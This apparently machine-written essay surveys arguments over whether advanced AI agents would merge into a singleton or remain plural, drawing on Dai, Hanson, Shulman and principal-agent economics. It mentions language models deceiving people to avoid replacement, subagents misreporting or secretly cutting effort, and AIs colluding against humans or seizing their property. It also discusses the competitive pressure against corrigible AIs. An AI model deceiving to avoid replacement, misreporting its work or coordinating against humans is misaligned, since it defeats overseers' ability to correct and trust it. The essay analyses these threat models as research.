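# Would Advanced AI Agents Stay Separate or Merge? The Arguments for Lasting Plurality

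## What merging means and why some expect AI agents to merge

Advanced AI agents with different goals could trade, sign agreements, compete and sometimes fight, much as states and companies do now. Some writers expect such agents to merge instead, meaning that two or more of them would hand their resources to one agent that pursues an agreed compromise between their goals. If this kept happening, a world with many powerful AI agents could end up with only one. The alternative is a lasting plurality, in which many agents with separate goals continue to hold power.

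The computer engineer Wei Dai made the best-known case for merging in *trade or merge?* (2008), a short message to SL4, a mailing list about the far future of technology. He compares the ongoing costs of trade with the one-time cost of a merger, using a few terms from economics and decision theory.

### Agents and utility functions

An agent, in this debate, is anything whose behavior people can predict by supposing that it has a goal and acts sensibly to reach it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) turns this idea into a formal test. Something is an agent, relative to a goal and a standard of rationality, if its policy meets that standard in every situation the model allows. One such standard is always choosing the policy with the best expected result given what everyone else is doing. Even a stone passes this test, because it behaves optimally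 for a goal that ranks all outcomes equally. The paper therefore calls an agent non-trivial only if its behavior changes with the situation.

The same approach works for groups. In actor-critic systems, a common design in machine learning, the critic predicts how much reward an action will bring and adjusts its predictions to reduce their error. The actor chooses actions that score well on those predictions. Neither part maximizes the reward itself, yet Jørgensen and colleagues show that modeling the pair as one reward-maximizing agent can describe their behavior faithfully. So a merged agent could run on millions of computers and still count as one agent, as long as we can predict what the whole system does from a single goal.

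A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent with one acts to make that number as high as it can on average. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) gives the textbook conditions for having one. The agent's preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two outcomes, it prefers one or is indifferent. They must also be transitive, so an agent that prefers x to y and y to z must prefer x to z. Given both, one can assign each outcome a number U so that U(x) > U(y) exactly when the agent prefers x to y. An agent that maximizes expected utility values a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

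A merged agent needs a utility function too. The usual proposal is a weighted sum of the originals,

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂,

where the weights w₁ and w₂ reflect how much each party's goal will count. This is the compromise utility function, and the parties have to agree on it before they merge.

### How a merger differs from conquest, treaties and trade

An entry on the forum LessWrong titled *value handshakes* quotes an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. Humans build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in another galaxy build one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks, and the two AIs eventually meet.

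The paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI could fight. The winner would pursue only its own goal, but both sides would spend resources on weapons that could have gone into paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might also end up too weak to resist a third party, and a desperate loser might do enormous damage before it was defeated. They could avoid this by agreeing to a treaty that gives each of them half the universe. They would then remain separate, keep their own goals and be able to trade. In a merger, the two AIs would rewrite themselves into a new one that values both paperclips and thumbtacks. If they agreed that the paperclip AI would have won a war with 60% probability, they would settle on a 60–40 mix of the two goals in favor of paperclips.

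A hypothetical example shows what a merger can add to a treaty. Suppose one region of space can yield 10 units of paperclips or 2 of thumbtacks, and another can yield 2 of paperclips or 10 of thumbtacks. If a treaty splits both regions in half, the paperclip AI makes 5 + 1 = 6 units and the thumbtack AI also makes 6. A merged agent that gave paperclips a weight of 0.6 and thumbtacks 0.4 would use the first region entirely for paperclips and the second entirely for thumbtacks, making 10 units of each. The treaty partners could get the same result by swapping halves, but they would have to notice the opportunity, negotiate terms and make sure both sides deliver, while the merged agent would only have to allocate the resources.

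The weights are trickier than the example suggests. If both regions were equally good for both products, an agent maximizing a weighted sum of 0.6 and 0.4 would make only paperclips, not a 60–40 mix, because every unit of resources would yield more weighted utility that way. One fix suggested in online discussion of the idea is for the agents to bargain over the odds of a lottery that sets the weights. The thumbtack AI would then have a 40% chance of the merged agent making only thumbtacks.

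In Alexander's version, the terms of the peace depend on each side's odds of winning a war. The result is still a merger rather than a conquest because both parties choose it over their other options.

The possible end point of merging is called a singleton. *What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain. The definition is broad. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that only enforces a few background rules discreetly. It could even arise because all advanced cultures came to accept the same values. It may also contain many different agents pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does.

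So a merger doesn't necessarily produce a singleton. If two out of ten agents merge, nine remain and the world is still plural. A singleton can also arise without a merger, for instance when one agent conquers the others. Dai claims that voluntary mergers, repeated often enough, could produce a singleton.

### Dai's argument: pay once instead of forever

Dai begins with two ordinary corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on more agency costs, which are the losses that arise when people who act for others pursue their own aims. For example, a manager may expand the company for personal gain at the shareholders' expense, and monitoring the manager also costs money. Given this tradeoff, some companies merge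 while others stay separate.

Dai suggests that the tradeoff may be very different for AIs. Two of them could design a third AI that tries to optimize a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. If they traded instead, they would keep facing the usual costs of trade, whereas the new AI would have no private aims to guard against. The original AIs would only need to check, while building it, that it will optimize the agreed function. Dai thinks this is much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running, because both parties can watch the new one being built from the start.

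Merging has a one-time cost, while trading has a cost every year, so the choice depends on how much the agents discount the future. If trading costs two agents c per year and they discount the future at a yearly rate r, trading forever costs them c/r in present value. If building and checking a joint successor costs K once, merging is cheaper whenever K is less than c/r. An agent that expects to last for millions of years and cares about the far future almost as much as the present has a tiny r, so even small yearly savings would justify a very expensive merger. The calculation differs for corporations because a merged company still pays agency costs every year.

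Dai wrote that, if the analysis is right, it may be that "any society of AIs will voluntarily merge into a singleton".

Participants in later online discussions tried to make the construction step more precise. In one sketch, two AIs exchange proposals until they agree on a joint decision procedure. They build a machine that runs it, each monitoring the work, then transfer everything they own to the machine and shut down. A toy game models the incentives. Each player sends a program to a building service, which builds one machine for every distinct program it receives. Each player then decides whether to let the machine play on its behalf in a prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which both players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to defect. Suppose both send the same program, which cooperates if everyone has handed over control and defects otherwise. A player who holds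 back gains nothing, because the machine will defect against it. Both handing over control is therefore an equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing its choice alone. Both staying out and defecting is also an equilibrium, because neither player gains by handing over control if it expects the other to stay out and defect.

The toy game assumes that both players can rely on the building service. Dai saw a similar difficulty for minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves. A group of them could agree that each will rewrite itself to maximize a common utility function, which should work as well as a merger if someone can verify and enforce the agreement. A trusted third party might do that, but neutral parties become scarce as groups combine. When only two blocs are left, there is no third party to verify and enforce an agreement between them, and Dai thought the process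 might stop there, just short of a singleton.

He was also wary of treating intelligence as only the pursuit of a fixed goal. Some things an intelligent being might want, such as answers to philosophical questions, do not look like quantities to maximize. He tentatively suggested that an AI might deal with such goals first, and that its remaining work would then look like ordinary optimization.

### Why it might matter: law and competition

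Dai returned to the subject in a 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. By then he thought AIs would probably be able to coordinate more easily than humans and on a larger scale, for example by merging, and he drew two consequences from this.

Whether AIs merge could affect the legal protection of humans. The economist Robin Hanson compared a future with vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need their neighbors to respect property rights. If robots keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect humans, humans could live comfortably on what they own. Dai replied that AIs able to merge their utility functions would have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves. Preserving today's legal institutions for the AI era would then do little for human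 safety.

The other consequence is that agents that can merge would tend to outcompete those that cannot, if coordination is a large part of what makes an AI competitive. Dai worried that this would disadvantage corrigible AIs, which let humans shut them down or change how they function. Such an AI seemingly could not merge with one that lacks this property or has it in a different form, so developers who build in human control might exclude their systems from the strongest coalitions. Dai also made a broader argument that does not depend on merging. AI designers can explore a far wider range of minds than biological evolution did, some of those minds will coordinate much better than humans, and competition gives designers a reason to look for them. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) makes a related argument about how large companies can grow.

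*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025) contrasts "AI monotheism", where one system takes all the power, with "AI polytheism", where perhaps trillions of AIs compete. Millidge notes that economics and game theory normally treat agents as indivisible, an assumption that may fail for AIs that could merge instead of trading. AIs might also exchange internal states directly and inspect one another's code, which would make close cooperation easier. He considers it very possible that the final outcome is a singleton. He also suggests a looser arrangement modeled on slime molds, whose cells gather into one body for a while and then separate.

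### What if there is no utility function to merge?

Soon after the 2019 post, a commenter questioned its assumption that AIs will have explicit utility functions. Even an AI that behaves as if it maximizes utility may store its goals in a neural network, in a form that nobody can easily write down, so two such AIs would have no explicit utility functions to add together.

Dai replied that the AIs might not need formulas if they could isolate the parts of their networks that do the evaluating and build a system that optimizes a weighted average of the outputs. He conceded that they would probably have to look inside those parts to settle on fair weights. If an AI's goals were too entangled with the rest of its network for this, he expected it to lose out to nearly equal rivals whose goals were separable. He also thought that self-improving AIs would probably end up representing their values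 explicitly, because this protects them from manipulation and from value drift, the gradual change of an agent's goals.

His most general answer doesn't require the AIs to have utility functions. Two AIs can negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise between their own. The nearest human equivalent is having and raising children together, although humans usually hand over their resources as late as they can, while merging AIs would do it as soon as the successor is ready.

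Research gives some idea of how far current language models are from having a utility function. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

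A more demanding test gave more mixed results. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from the same collection, wrote a sequence of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model with coherent values should never become less likely to choose an outcome as the outcome improves. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the sequences passed on average. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, reached 80.1%. Larger models were not reliably more coherent, and GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4. Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models more coherent. One small dip is enough to fail a whole sequence, however, and the models' choices did mostly move in the right direction.

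Current models, then, seem to have rough preference rankings with many local contradictions. These contradictions make it harder to add two utility functions together. They are less of a problem for Dai's fallback, because parties can bargain over a successor without first writing down everything they want, though they would still need to know their own goals well enough to recognize a good deal. Both studies used survey-style questions, and the answers may be a poor guide to the behavior of far more capable agents with real resources at stake.

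### What the case for merging needs

With or without explicit utility functions, the expectation that AI agents will merge rests on five premises:

- The gain is large. Bargaining, guarding and fighting must cost separate agents more than it costs them to design, build and check a successor.
- The handover is safe. No party can come out ahead by seizing what the others have transferred before the merger is complete.
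- The parts are loyal. The merged agent will presumably act through many copies and subsystems, and these must serve its goal without the constant supervision that companies need.
- The compromise lasts. The agreed weights must go on governing the merged agent after circumstances change and one side comes to regret the terms.
- The partners are willing. Each agent must prefer joining to staying outside, even if it could sit back and let the others merge.

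## Hanson's forecast of many competing emulated minds

The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes in unusual detail a future that no single agent controls. The book is about emulations, or ems, which are software copies of particular human brains, accurate enough to think and work as those people would. Hanson expects trillions of ems to work for competing firms in competing cities, and to keep the peace mainly through property and contracts.

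Hanson assumes one new technology, cheap brain emulation, and then applies standard physics, computer science and economics to one part of life after another. When he has to pick a value for something, he picks the most likely or the simplest. Two of his assumptions matter for merging. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He also assumes that scientists still understand brains too poorly to usefully redesign an em's mind, though they can copy it, run it faster or slower and make a few tweaks.

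Hanson does not claim much certainty for his forecast. He expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% overall, in a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016).

### From cheap copies to competing cities

Raising and training a human worker takes decades, but copying an em requires only a blank computer. Suppose a skilled em earns $20 an hour and the hardware to run it rents for $1. Anyone allowed to copy the em can make $19 an hour on each extra copy. The new copies compete for the same jobs, which pushes wages down, and they need hardware, which pushes rents up. Copying stays profitable until wages fall to roughly the cost of running the em. Hanson had already made this argument in his 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First*. In the book, 1,000 scanned humans and 1,000 useful mind tweaks create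 enough competition to bring almost all wages within a factor of four of running costs.

Cheap copying also speeds up growth. Factories can make machines quickly today, but the supply of people grows slowly, which limits economic growth. Once factories can produce labor as fast as everything else, growth depends on how soon they can duplicate their own equipment, which Hanson puts at one to three months with current technology. He gets a similar figure from history. The farming economy grew much faster than the foraging economy, and the industrial economy much faster than farming, so another jump of that size would mean a doubling time of about a week to a month. Today's economy doubles about every fifteen years. Hanson settles on one month for the emulation economy, which would make it about 4,000 times larger after a year.

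Employers would mostly copy the best workers, so most wages would go to copies of about 1,000 people. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan. Clan members would trust one another more than families or identical twins do today, and clans would raise money, accept legal liability and negotiate over labor as units. Short-lived copies called spurs would do most of the work, starting at the beginning of a workday and ending or retiring when it is over. Alexander gives the example of an employer who saves a copy of a surgeon after a good night's sleep. Whenever the working copy tires, the employer deletes it and starts again from the saved one.

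Firms are larger and better managed than today's, and they hire from several clans because good work teams combine different information and styles of thinking. Most ems live in a few dense city-states. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience a one-hour flight as about six weeks, and it could meet comfortably in virtual reality only with ems less than 15 kilometers away. Such delays would make it hard for one center to manage the whole world in detail.

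Some legal work gets easier with ems. Archived copies can show what an em knew or intended, and police spurs can search private records and report only the crimes they find. Ems can also use a "safe", a sealed computer that outputs a single bit of information. If two ems each put a copy of themselves inside, one copy can share its secrets with the other, and the safe reports only whether the other copy was persuaded. Dai's case for merging rested partly on separate agents missing deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A safe would let them make some of those deals while staying separate.

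### Why Hanson expects no singleton

Hanson expects power to be spread across many clans, firms and cities. Shifting coalitions of clans may dominate politics inside firms and cities, and the lobbying and constant changes would be expensive. A global authority could limit copying and so stop wages from falling, but it would need strong surveillance, which Hanson considers hard to manage. He also expects the economy to double many times before anyone builds human-level AI by other means, and thinks it quite unlikely that such an AI would suddenly take over the world from one small place.

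Some details of Hanson's book count against lasting plurality. In his scenario, strong central rulers become more feasible, because a leader can run faster than everyone else and put copies of itself in positions of trust. Hanson also lists mind merging and stronger global governance as possible variations on his main scenario.

Hanson's forecast also depends partly on his assumption that nobody can redesign an em's mind. Under that assumption, two ems cannot build a third that pursues a weighted sum of their goals, which rules out Dai's kind of merger. Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two by the calendar, although fast ems would experience this as millennia. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Alexander's review, therefore called the scenario very incomplete, since superintelligent AI would follow and might replace the ems as well. So even if Hanson is right about the em era,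 agents that can redesign themselves might merge soon afterward.

### Shulman's case for superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman starts with much the same economy as Hanson, but he expects competition to favor much more unified groups. He calls them superorganisms, groups of related ems whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

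Human productivity varies greatly with fatigue, distraction and boredom. A group could save an em at its peak, copy it for each short task and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than about an hour. The group could also try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best performers as templates for the next generation and delete the rest. Members of a superorganism would accept deletion, which self-interested ems would try to escape.

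The same tools can produce loyalty. A group would put copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and observe their software directly. Once it had found a loyal copy, it could save its state and run as many copies as it liked. Experience might change a copy's values, so after a short period of work the group would replace it with a fresh copy from the saved state.

Shulman does not think willing candidates would be hard to find. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death. Even an em that cared only about its own future copies would want those copies to care about one another. If A creates B and C and cares equally about both, A does best when B and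 C also care equally about each other.

In a subsistence economy, a small advantage is enough to take over. If ordinary ems spend their whole wage on hardware, a lineage that is 10% more productive can bid 10% more for the same computers, and the others can no longer afford to run. Superorganisms would also have less trouble with piracy, because their members would refrain from excess copying on their own. A company that develops a better em needs patents and courts to stop others from copying it without a license. Governments could ban superorganisms, but a country that did so might quickly fall behind one that allowed them.

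Shulman's starkest example is a war between two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whoever strikes first destroys the other side completely, but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's population. Self-interested individuals would each face a 90% chance of death and so have a strong reason not to attack. A superorganism could treat the loss as ordinary deletion and rebuild its population with the spoils of war. At Hanson's doubling time of one month, a population cut to a tenth would recover in a little over three months, provided its surviving factories could keep up that pace.

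Superorganisms could also enforce treaties. Each party would contribute copies to joint monitoring teams, which would work inside open-source software that protects them from tampering. Any team member could alert the world to a violation. The parties would keep messages short and public to prevent hidden codes, and would regularly restore the monitors to their saved states. A country could then admit inspectors without fearing that they would leak its secrets. Shulman thinks enough such agreements could produce a singleton.

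This would be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, but it need not involve a merger in Dai's sense, because the superorganisms could keep their separate goals while submitting to common enforcement. Shulman argues that they would have a strong motive to submit. Without common enforcement, competition would force everyone to adopt risky changes to their minds, and might lead rival space colonists to spend nearly all available resources on expanding faster.

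### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He reads Shulman as arguing generally that evolution leads to superorganisms, because sharing values brings large gains with few drawbacks, and more specifically that sharing values is especially easy for ems.

Hanson counters the general argument by noting that values tend to be more integrated in one animal's brain than in its family or species, and in a team or firm than in a nation. This is a good reason not to assume that a whole world can be loyal because a team can. But species and nations consist of individuals with different genes and upbringings, and nobody could restore them from a saved file. Shulman proposes to remove that source of disagreement, so the pattern means he has more to prove but does not refute him.

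Hanson also notes that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. Two rescue teams that both want to save everyone may search the same building twice and leave another unsearched. They need information and a plan, which they can often get without sharing all their values. A central planner may lack the local knowledge to provide these, as the economist Friedrich Hayek argued. This weakens the case that shared values lead to efficient organization. But it doesn't undermine the war example, where the superorganism's advantage comes from its members' willingness to die.

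Hanson reads Shulman's general argument as assuming that values are like a small file that every part of a large mind could easily store. He doubts that values are so separate from the rest of a mind. Parts of a large system that adapt to different conditions may develop different values, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. This objection has little force against short-lived copies, because a saved state contains the whole mind and nobody has to locate the values in it. It has more force against merging, because restoring a saved state can produce a million copies of one person but can't combine two people with different aims.

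Hanson's point about innovation is a more direct objection to Shulman's proposal. If a group relies on brief copies of one central em, the copies cannot build up experience in different jobs. If it lets them specialize, there may be no easy way to combine what they have learned into one mind, and the em with the best average performance may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Shulman does allow a group to save new versions after training, so it could keep a template for each occupation, but it would then have to keep testing whether the templates still shared its aims. Hanson's book suggests that the loss of learning is bearable for most tasks, since he expects brief copies, which he calls spurs, to do most em work because they cut costs by a factor of two or three.

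Hanson also argues that genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped human minds to work in loyal teams, so making them even more loyal might make them worse in other ways, such as less mentally agile. That is possible, but he doesn't estimate how large the loss would be, and evolution never involved testing a million copies of one mind under controlled conditions.

His best answer to Shulman's economic case is that property, contracts and trade can provide most of the same gains. An em can agree to the terms of its life before anyone creates it, including an end date when it can no longer pay for hardware. Employers would have to select for ems willing to accept such deals, but much less than they would have to select for ems devoted to a superorganism. A superorganism would still need the legal system, because its members would need protection from theft and enslavement by other ems.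 Once that system exists, applying it among copies of the same em adds little cost.

This removes much of the productivity gap that was supposed to drive ordinary ems out of business. It works less well where no court has authority over both sides. Hanson quotes the war example but never answers it directly. *The Age of Em* does note that ems would still fear war's destruction, even if they need not fear death. A superorganism facing the loss of 90% of its computers might well hesitate for the same reason.

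Hanson concludes that Shulman has shown at most that em organizations may be somewhat larger than today's, not that one would span civilization. The burden of proof here does lie with Shulman, because even if competition favors superorganisms over independent ems, dozens of superorganisms could still compete with one another. A singleton would also require treaties between groups with different values, and Shulman's loyalty methods alone would not produce them.

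Hanson later conceded that all the ems doing a certain range of tasks may be copies of one intensely trained em, because training workers has some efficient scale. He accepts that these copies would find it easier to agree on values and so would coordinate a bit better, but he sees no particular reason for this to produce much more coordination on larger scales.

### Critics of the book

The economist Bryan Caplan published ten criticisms of *The Age of Em* on the website Econlib in June 2016. Several are relevant to how many independent agents an em world would contain and how stable that world would be.

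Hanson often reasons that ems will behave like people because they are copies of people. Caplan replies that employers would choose whom to copy, and would probably pick the most robot-like people, such as humble workaholics who serve without complaint. If Caplan is right, most ems would act more like tools than like independent parties, and the number of competing powers would depend on how many owners the ems had. Hanson wrote in reply to readers' comments that control isn't always so easy, and gave the example of shareholders, who have little control over public companies.

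Caplan calls the arguments for monthly doubling "astoundingly weak". He expects zoning rules, scarce natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks to slow growth, and would be amazed if ems even doubled the current growth rate. Shulman's scenario also depends on fast growth, because he expects a leading nation to pull ahead before others can respond. Slower growth would give rivals time to copy the leader's methods or form alliances.

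Caplan also questions whether law would protect humans for long. He calculates that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance would be about 40% per human year. This implies around 100 em generations in a year (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39). The same arithmetic applies to plurality. If each generation had a small chance of uniting under one power, and such a union were hard to undo, a world that looked stable to its inhabitants could still become a singleton within a few calendar years.

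Alexander thinks the book portrays ems as too human. Drugs can already suppress sexual desire or sharpen attention, and software tweaks could do this more precisely and with fewer side effects. Employers might also gain control of the brain's reward centers and produce workers who want to think only about their current task. This makes Shulman's superorganisms look easier to build, since a group could create loyalty directly instead of searching for it.

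He also objected to Hanson's view that brain emulation would arrive before human-level AI. Hanson had informally asked AI experts how far their fields had come toward human ability in twenty years. Many said 5–10%, so he concluded that human-level AI would probably take at least 400 years. Alexander complained that Hanson set aside formal surveys with much shorter estimates, yet accepted that brain emulation would arrive within about a century because a few enthusiasts predicted it. Hanson still put AI at least a century away in a 2019 conversation with the research group AI Impacts. Events have favored Alexander on this point, since trained AI systems already do a wide range of human work and nobody has emulated a human brain.

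### Law and competition between AIs

Hanson also has an argument for plurality that does not depend on ems. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) he argues that people should want future robots to be capable and law-abiding, and should worry much less about what else the robots want. He compares robots to immigrants, whose tastes may matter a little to you, for instance if more hikers crowd your favorite trails, and whose politics may matter if they can vote. But if robots trade for what they want under a law that everyone accepts, their goals need not match anyone else's.

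Shared law removes one motive for merging, since agents could live together without a common goal. But this works only if no agent or alliance is strong enough to ignore the law. A reader raised this problem in the comments and argued that the law would have to include effective ways to prevent centralized power. So shared law can help preserve a balance between many agents, but it cannot explain why that balance would arise.

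Hanson's usual explanation is competition. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he imagines many suppliers selling AI systems of similar ability, which improve gradually and specialize in different tasks. Armies are limited by other armies, and employers by their workers' ability to leave. He expects AIs in the same roles to face similar limits. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky claims instead that AIs with general abilities would naturally merge into one system and escape these limits. Hanson says Yudkowsky claims this "quite implausibly", but gives no separate argument against it. He argues at more length against the possibility that a single power would emerge because one AI suddenly outgrew all the others.

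In a LessWrong discussion of the post, Kokotajlo replied that AIs could act together against humans even if they disagreed about much else. He pointed to European powers that fought one another while dividing up other continents. He also suggested that rival AI factions might never exist, because all the AIs could be copies of one base model or have similar training. In a reply, someone who appears to be Hanson accepted that AIs could become powerful but doubted that they would naturally form a coalition against humans. The European example supports temporary cooperation more than merging, since those empires kept separate goals and armies. The suggestion about copies is a more serious challenge to Hanson, because it extends the concession he made to Shulman.

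In *AI Risk, Again* (March 2023), Hanson considered ems and other kinds of AI together. The leaders of today's organizations take some benefits for themselves at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers. He expects AI-run ventures to be harder for humans to control, but thinks even two to four times the present losses would be tolerable. Some ventures would suffer the equivalent of a coup, which would do limited damage as long as each was a small part of the economy. An AI that tried to outgrow the rest of the world would have to manage enormous internal coordination problems. Hanson does not show that advanced AIs would fail to manage them, and a merged agent might have such problems long before it controlled everything.

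### What changes if the agents are trained

Hanson's economic forecast depends mainly on emulated minds being cheap to copy, and developers can copy trained AI systems cheaply too. Wages could therefore fall and growth speed up without any emulated brains. Hanson proposed a study of AI as ordinary software in *AI as Software Broad Analysis* (2015). His argument against merging is harder to apply to trained AI systems.

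Developers can change a trained system far more freely than Hanson's engineers can change an em. They can retrain it, join it to other systems or use it to help build a successor, so the kind of merger that the em scenario rules out becomes possible. But they may still be unable to find its values and combine them with another system's, in which case Hanson's doubts about separating values from the rest of a mind fully apply.

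Trained systems may also be easier than ems to turn into a superorganism, because ems inherit human fears and attachments, while developers could train an AI from the start to accept deletion. Language models are already routinely run by restoring a saved state, a technique that Shulman presents as extraordinary. But a trained system may not have a person's familiarity with the law or respect for it. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes that developers design AI agents to obey human laws, which would build in something that Hanson hoped to get from shared institutions.

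The largest change may be the size of the groups that share training. Hanson's 1,000 clans come from 1,000 different people, each with a separate history. Singer and Garzino Demo observe in *The Future of AI Is Many, Not One* (2026) that AI research concentrates on building single, maximally powerful models that developers can adapt to many tasks. One training run could therefore supply workers for a large part of the economy, and the efficient scale of training, which Hanson treated as a minor exception, could become very large. Those workers would still serve different customers, with different instructions and information. Copies of one model could negotiate against each other if they mainly pursue their customers' goals, but they could have reason to cooperate across firms if training gives them strong goals of their own.

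## Whether the parts of a merged system would serve the whole

A merged agent in charge of a large share of the economy would have to delegate work to many subagents, which could be copies of itself, specialized models or systems that the original agents had built. Dai's case for merging assumes that these subagents would serve the agreed goal without the supervision that companies need. Economists have spent decades studying why human organizations need so much supervision.

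### Hidden actions and hidden information

In a principal–agent problem, one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent, in a narrower sense than elsewhere in this debate). The agent has different aims and knows things the principal does not. It may hide its actions, as when an employee puts in little effort once hired. It may also hide information about itself before the deal, much as a used-car seller may hide a defect. Economists call the first problem moral hazard and the second adverse selection.

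*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard a miner works. The miner finds gold worth either $2,000 or $500, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one in three to two in three. If the wage is the same either way, the miner has no reason to work hard, and the owner can expect $1,000 before wages. With a $100 bonus for the larger find, the miner earns about $33 more on average by working hard. If the miner would make the extra effort for less than that, the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433.

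The owner could also watch the miner. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, notes that complete monitoring solves the problem in simple cases, because the principal can punish the wrong action directly. But he adds that complete monitoring is usually impossible or too expensive. He proved that any extra information about the agent's action, even if imperfect, can make both sides better off. This helps explain why companies spend so much on supervisors and accounts.

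Rauba and colleagues argue that an AI supervisor and its subagents face the same problem. Each subagent has its own instructions, tools and documents. The supervisor can consider only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so it cannot take in everything its subagents have seen. If it checked every step, there would be little point in delegating. The subagents' extra information can do harm if they report untruthfully or want something different from what the supervisor wants. Rauba and colleagues doubt that subagents will always be truthful and share the supervisor's goals, and cite experiments in which language models deceived people to avoid being replaced.

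Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model what happens when an AI subagent does have aims of its own. The subagent secretly chooses which language model to run and how many tokens, or small pieces of text, to spend on the task. The principal sees only the accuracy of the result and pays the subagent a share b of its value. Accuracy rises with the number of tokens x, but each extra token helps less:

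accuracy = M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where M is the best accuracy the model can reach and k measures how quickly it gets there. If each token costs c, let τ = c/(Mk). When only one model is available, the subagent's most profitable choice gives an accuracy of M(1 − τ/b), and the principal does best by offering b = √τ.

If τ is 0.04, for instance, the principal offers 20% of the value and gets 80% of the best possible accuracy. A subagent that shared the principal's goal would act as if it received the full value, spending twice as many tokens and reaching 96%. Net of token costs, the contract produces about 12% less value than the two could have created together. When there are several models to choose from, the share may also have to be large enough to stop the subagent from secretly using a cheaper one.

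Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to the performance of real open-weight models on mathematics and general knowledge questions. Simple learning programs in the roles of principal and subagent settled on contracts close to the predicted ones. So separate AIs could delegate to each other fairly well without merging. A merger would eliminate only the losses that remain under these contracts, though those could add up to a lot over a long enough future.

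### Losses that compound from level to level

The economist Oliver Williamson thought hierarchies waste effort even when everyone in them is loyal. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), he drew on experiments in which people passed a story or picture along a chain. In one, eighteen people each redrew the previous person's drawing, and an owl turned into a recognizable cat. Orders passed down a company and reports passed up it become distorted in similar ways. As a company grows, its head also has to give up detail about each part to keep track of the whole.

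Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, restate the model. Let α be the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate actually carries out. If α is the same at every level, an organization with n levels carries out a fraction

A = α^(n−1)

of what its head intends. The exponent is n − 1 because six levels have only five handovers between them. With 90% compliance, five handovers leave 59% of the original intent (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). With 99% compliance, they leave 95%.

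This limits the size of a firm. If each manager supervises s people, another level multiplies the wage bill by about s but multiplies useful output by only αs. Growth eventually becomes unprofitable, at a size that depends heavily on α. Suppose each manager supervises ten people and earns 1.5 times what they earn, and a worker's wage is 40% of what perfectly directed work would bring in after other costs. Williamson's profit formula then gives a best size of eight levels when α is 0.9 and 75 levels when α is 0.99. A firm with 75 levels would have 10⁷⁴ workers at the bottom, far more than any economy could hold. So control loss would restrict a merged AI only if its parts complied noticeably less than 99% of the time, or if compliance fell as the system grew.

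The agents that might merge already have internal hierarchies. Putting a new head above two of them adds one level, which reduces useful output by 10% when compliance (α) is 0.9 and by 1% when it is 0.99. The merger is worthwhile if it prevents larger losses from bargaining and conflict. Combining about 1,000 agents in pairs would add ten levels, after which 35% of the intent would remain if α is 0.9, and 90% would remain if α is 0.99.

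Economists have disputed whether the limit exists. Calvo and Wellisz argued in 1978 that it depends on how workers are supervised, and disappears if they cannot tell when someone is checking them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, citing a later mathematical refutation. Surprise checks might still be easier with AI subagents than with office workers, if the subagents cannot distinguish a test from real work.

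Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also simulated a boss and a completely honest worker who slightly garble each other's messages. In eight of ten runs, the boss suddenly and permanently lost control within 100 rounds of decisions. But this happened only when they assumed that distortion gets disproportionately worse as the boss's information deteriorates. Under a simpler linear assumption, the boss's control went up and down without collapsing. They based the stronger assumption on experiments with human memory, which may not apply to AIs that can send each other exact records.

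### Why teams shirk

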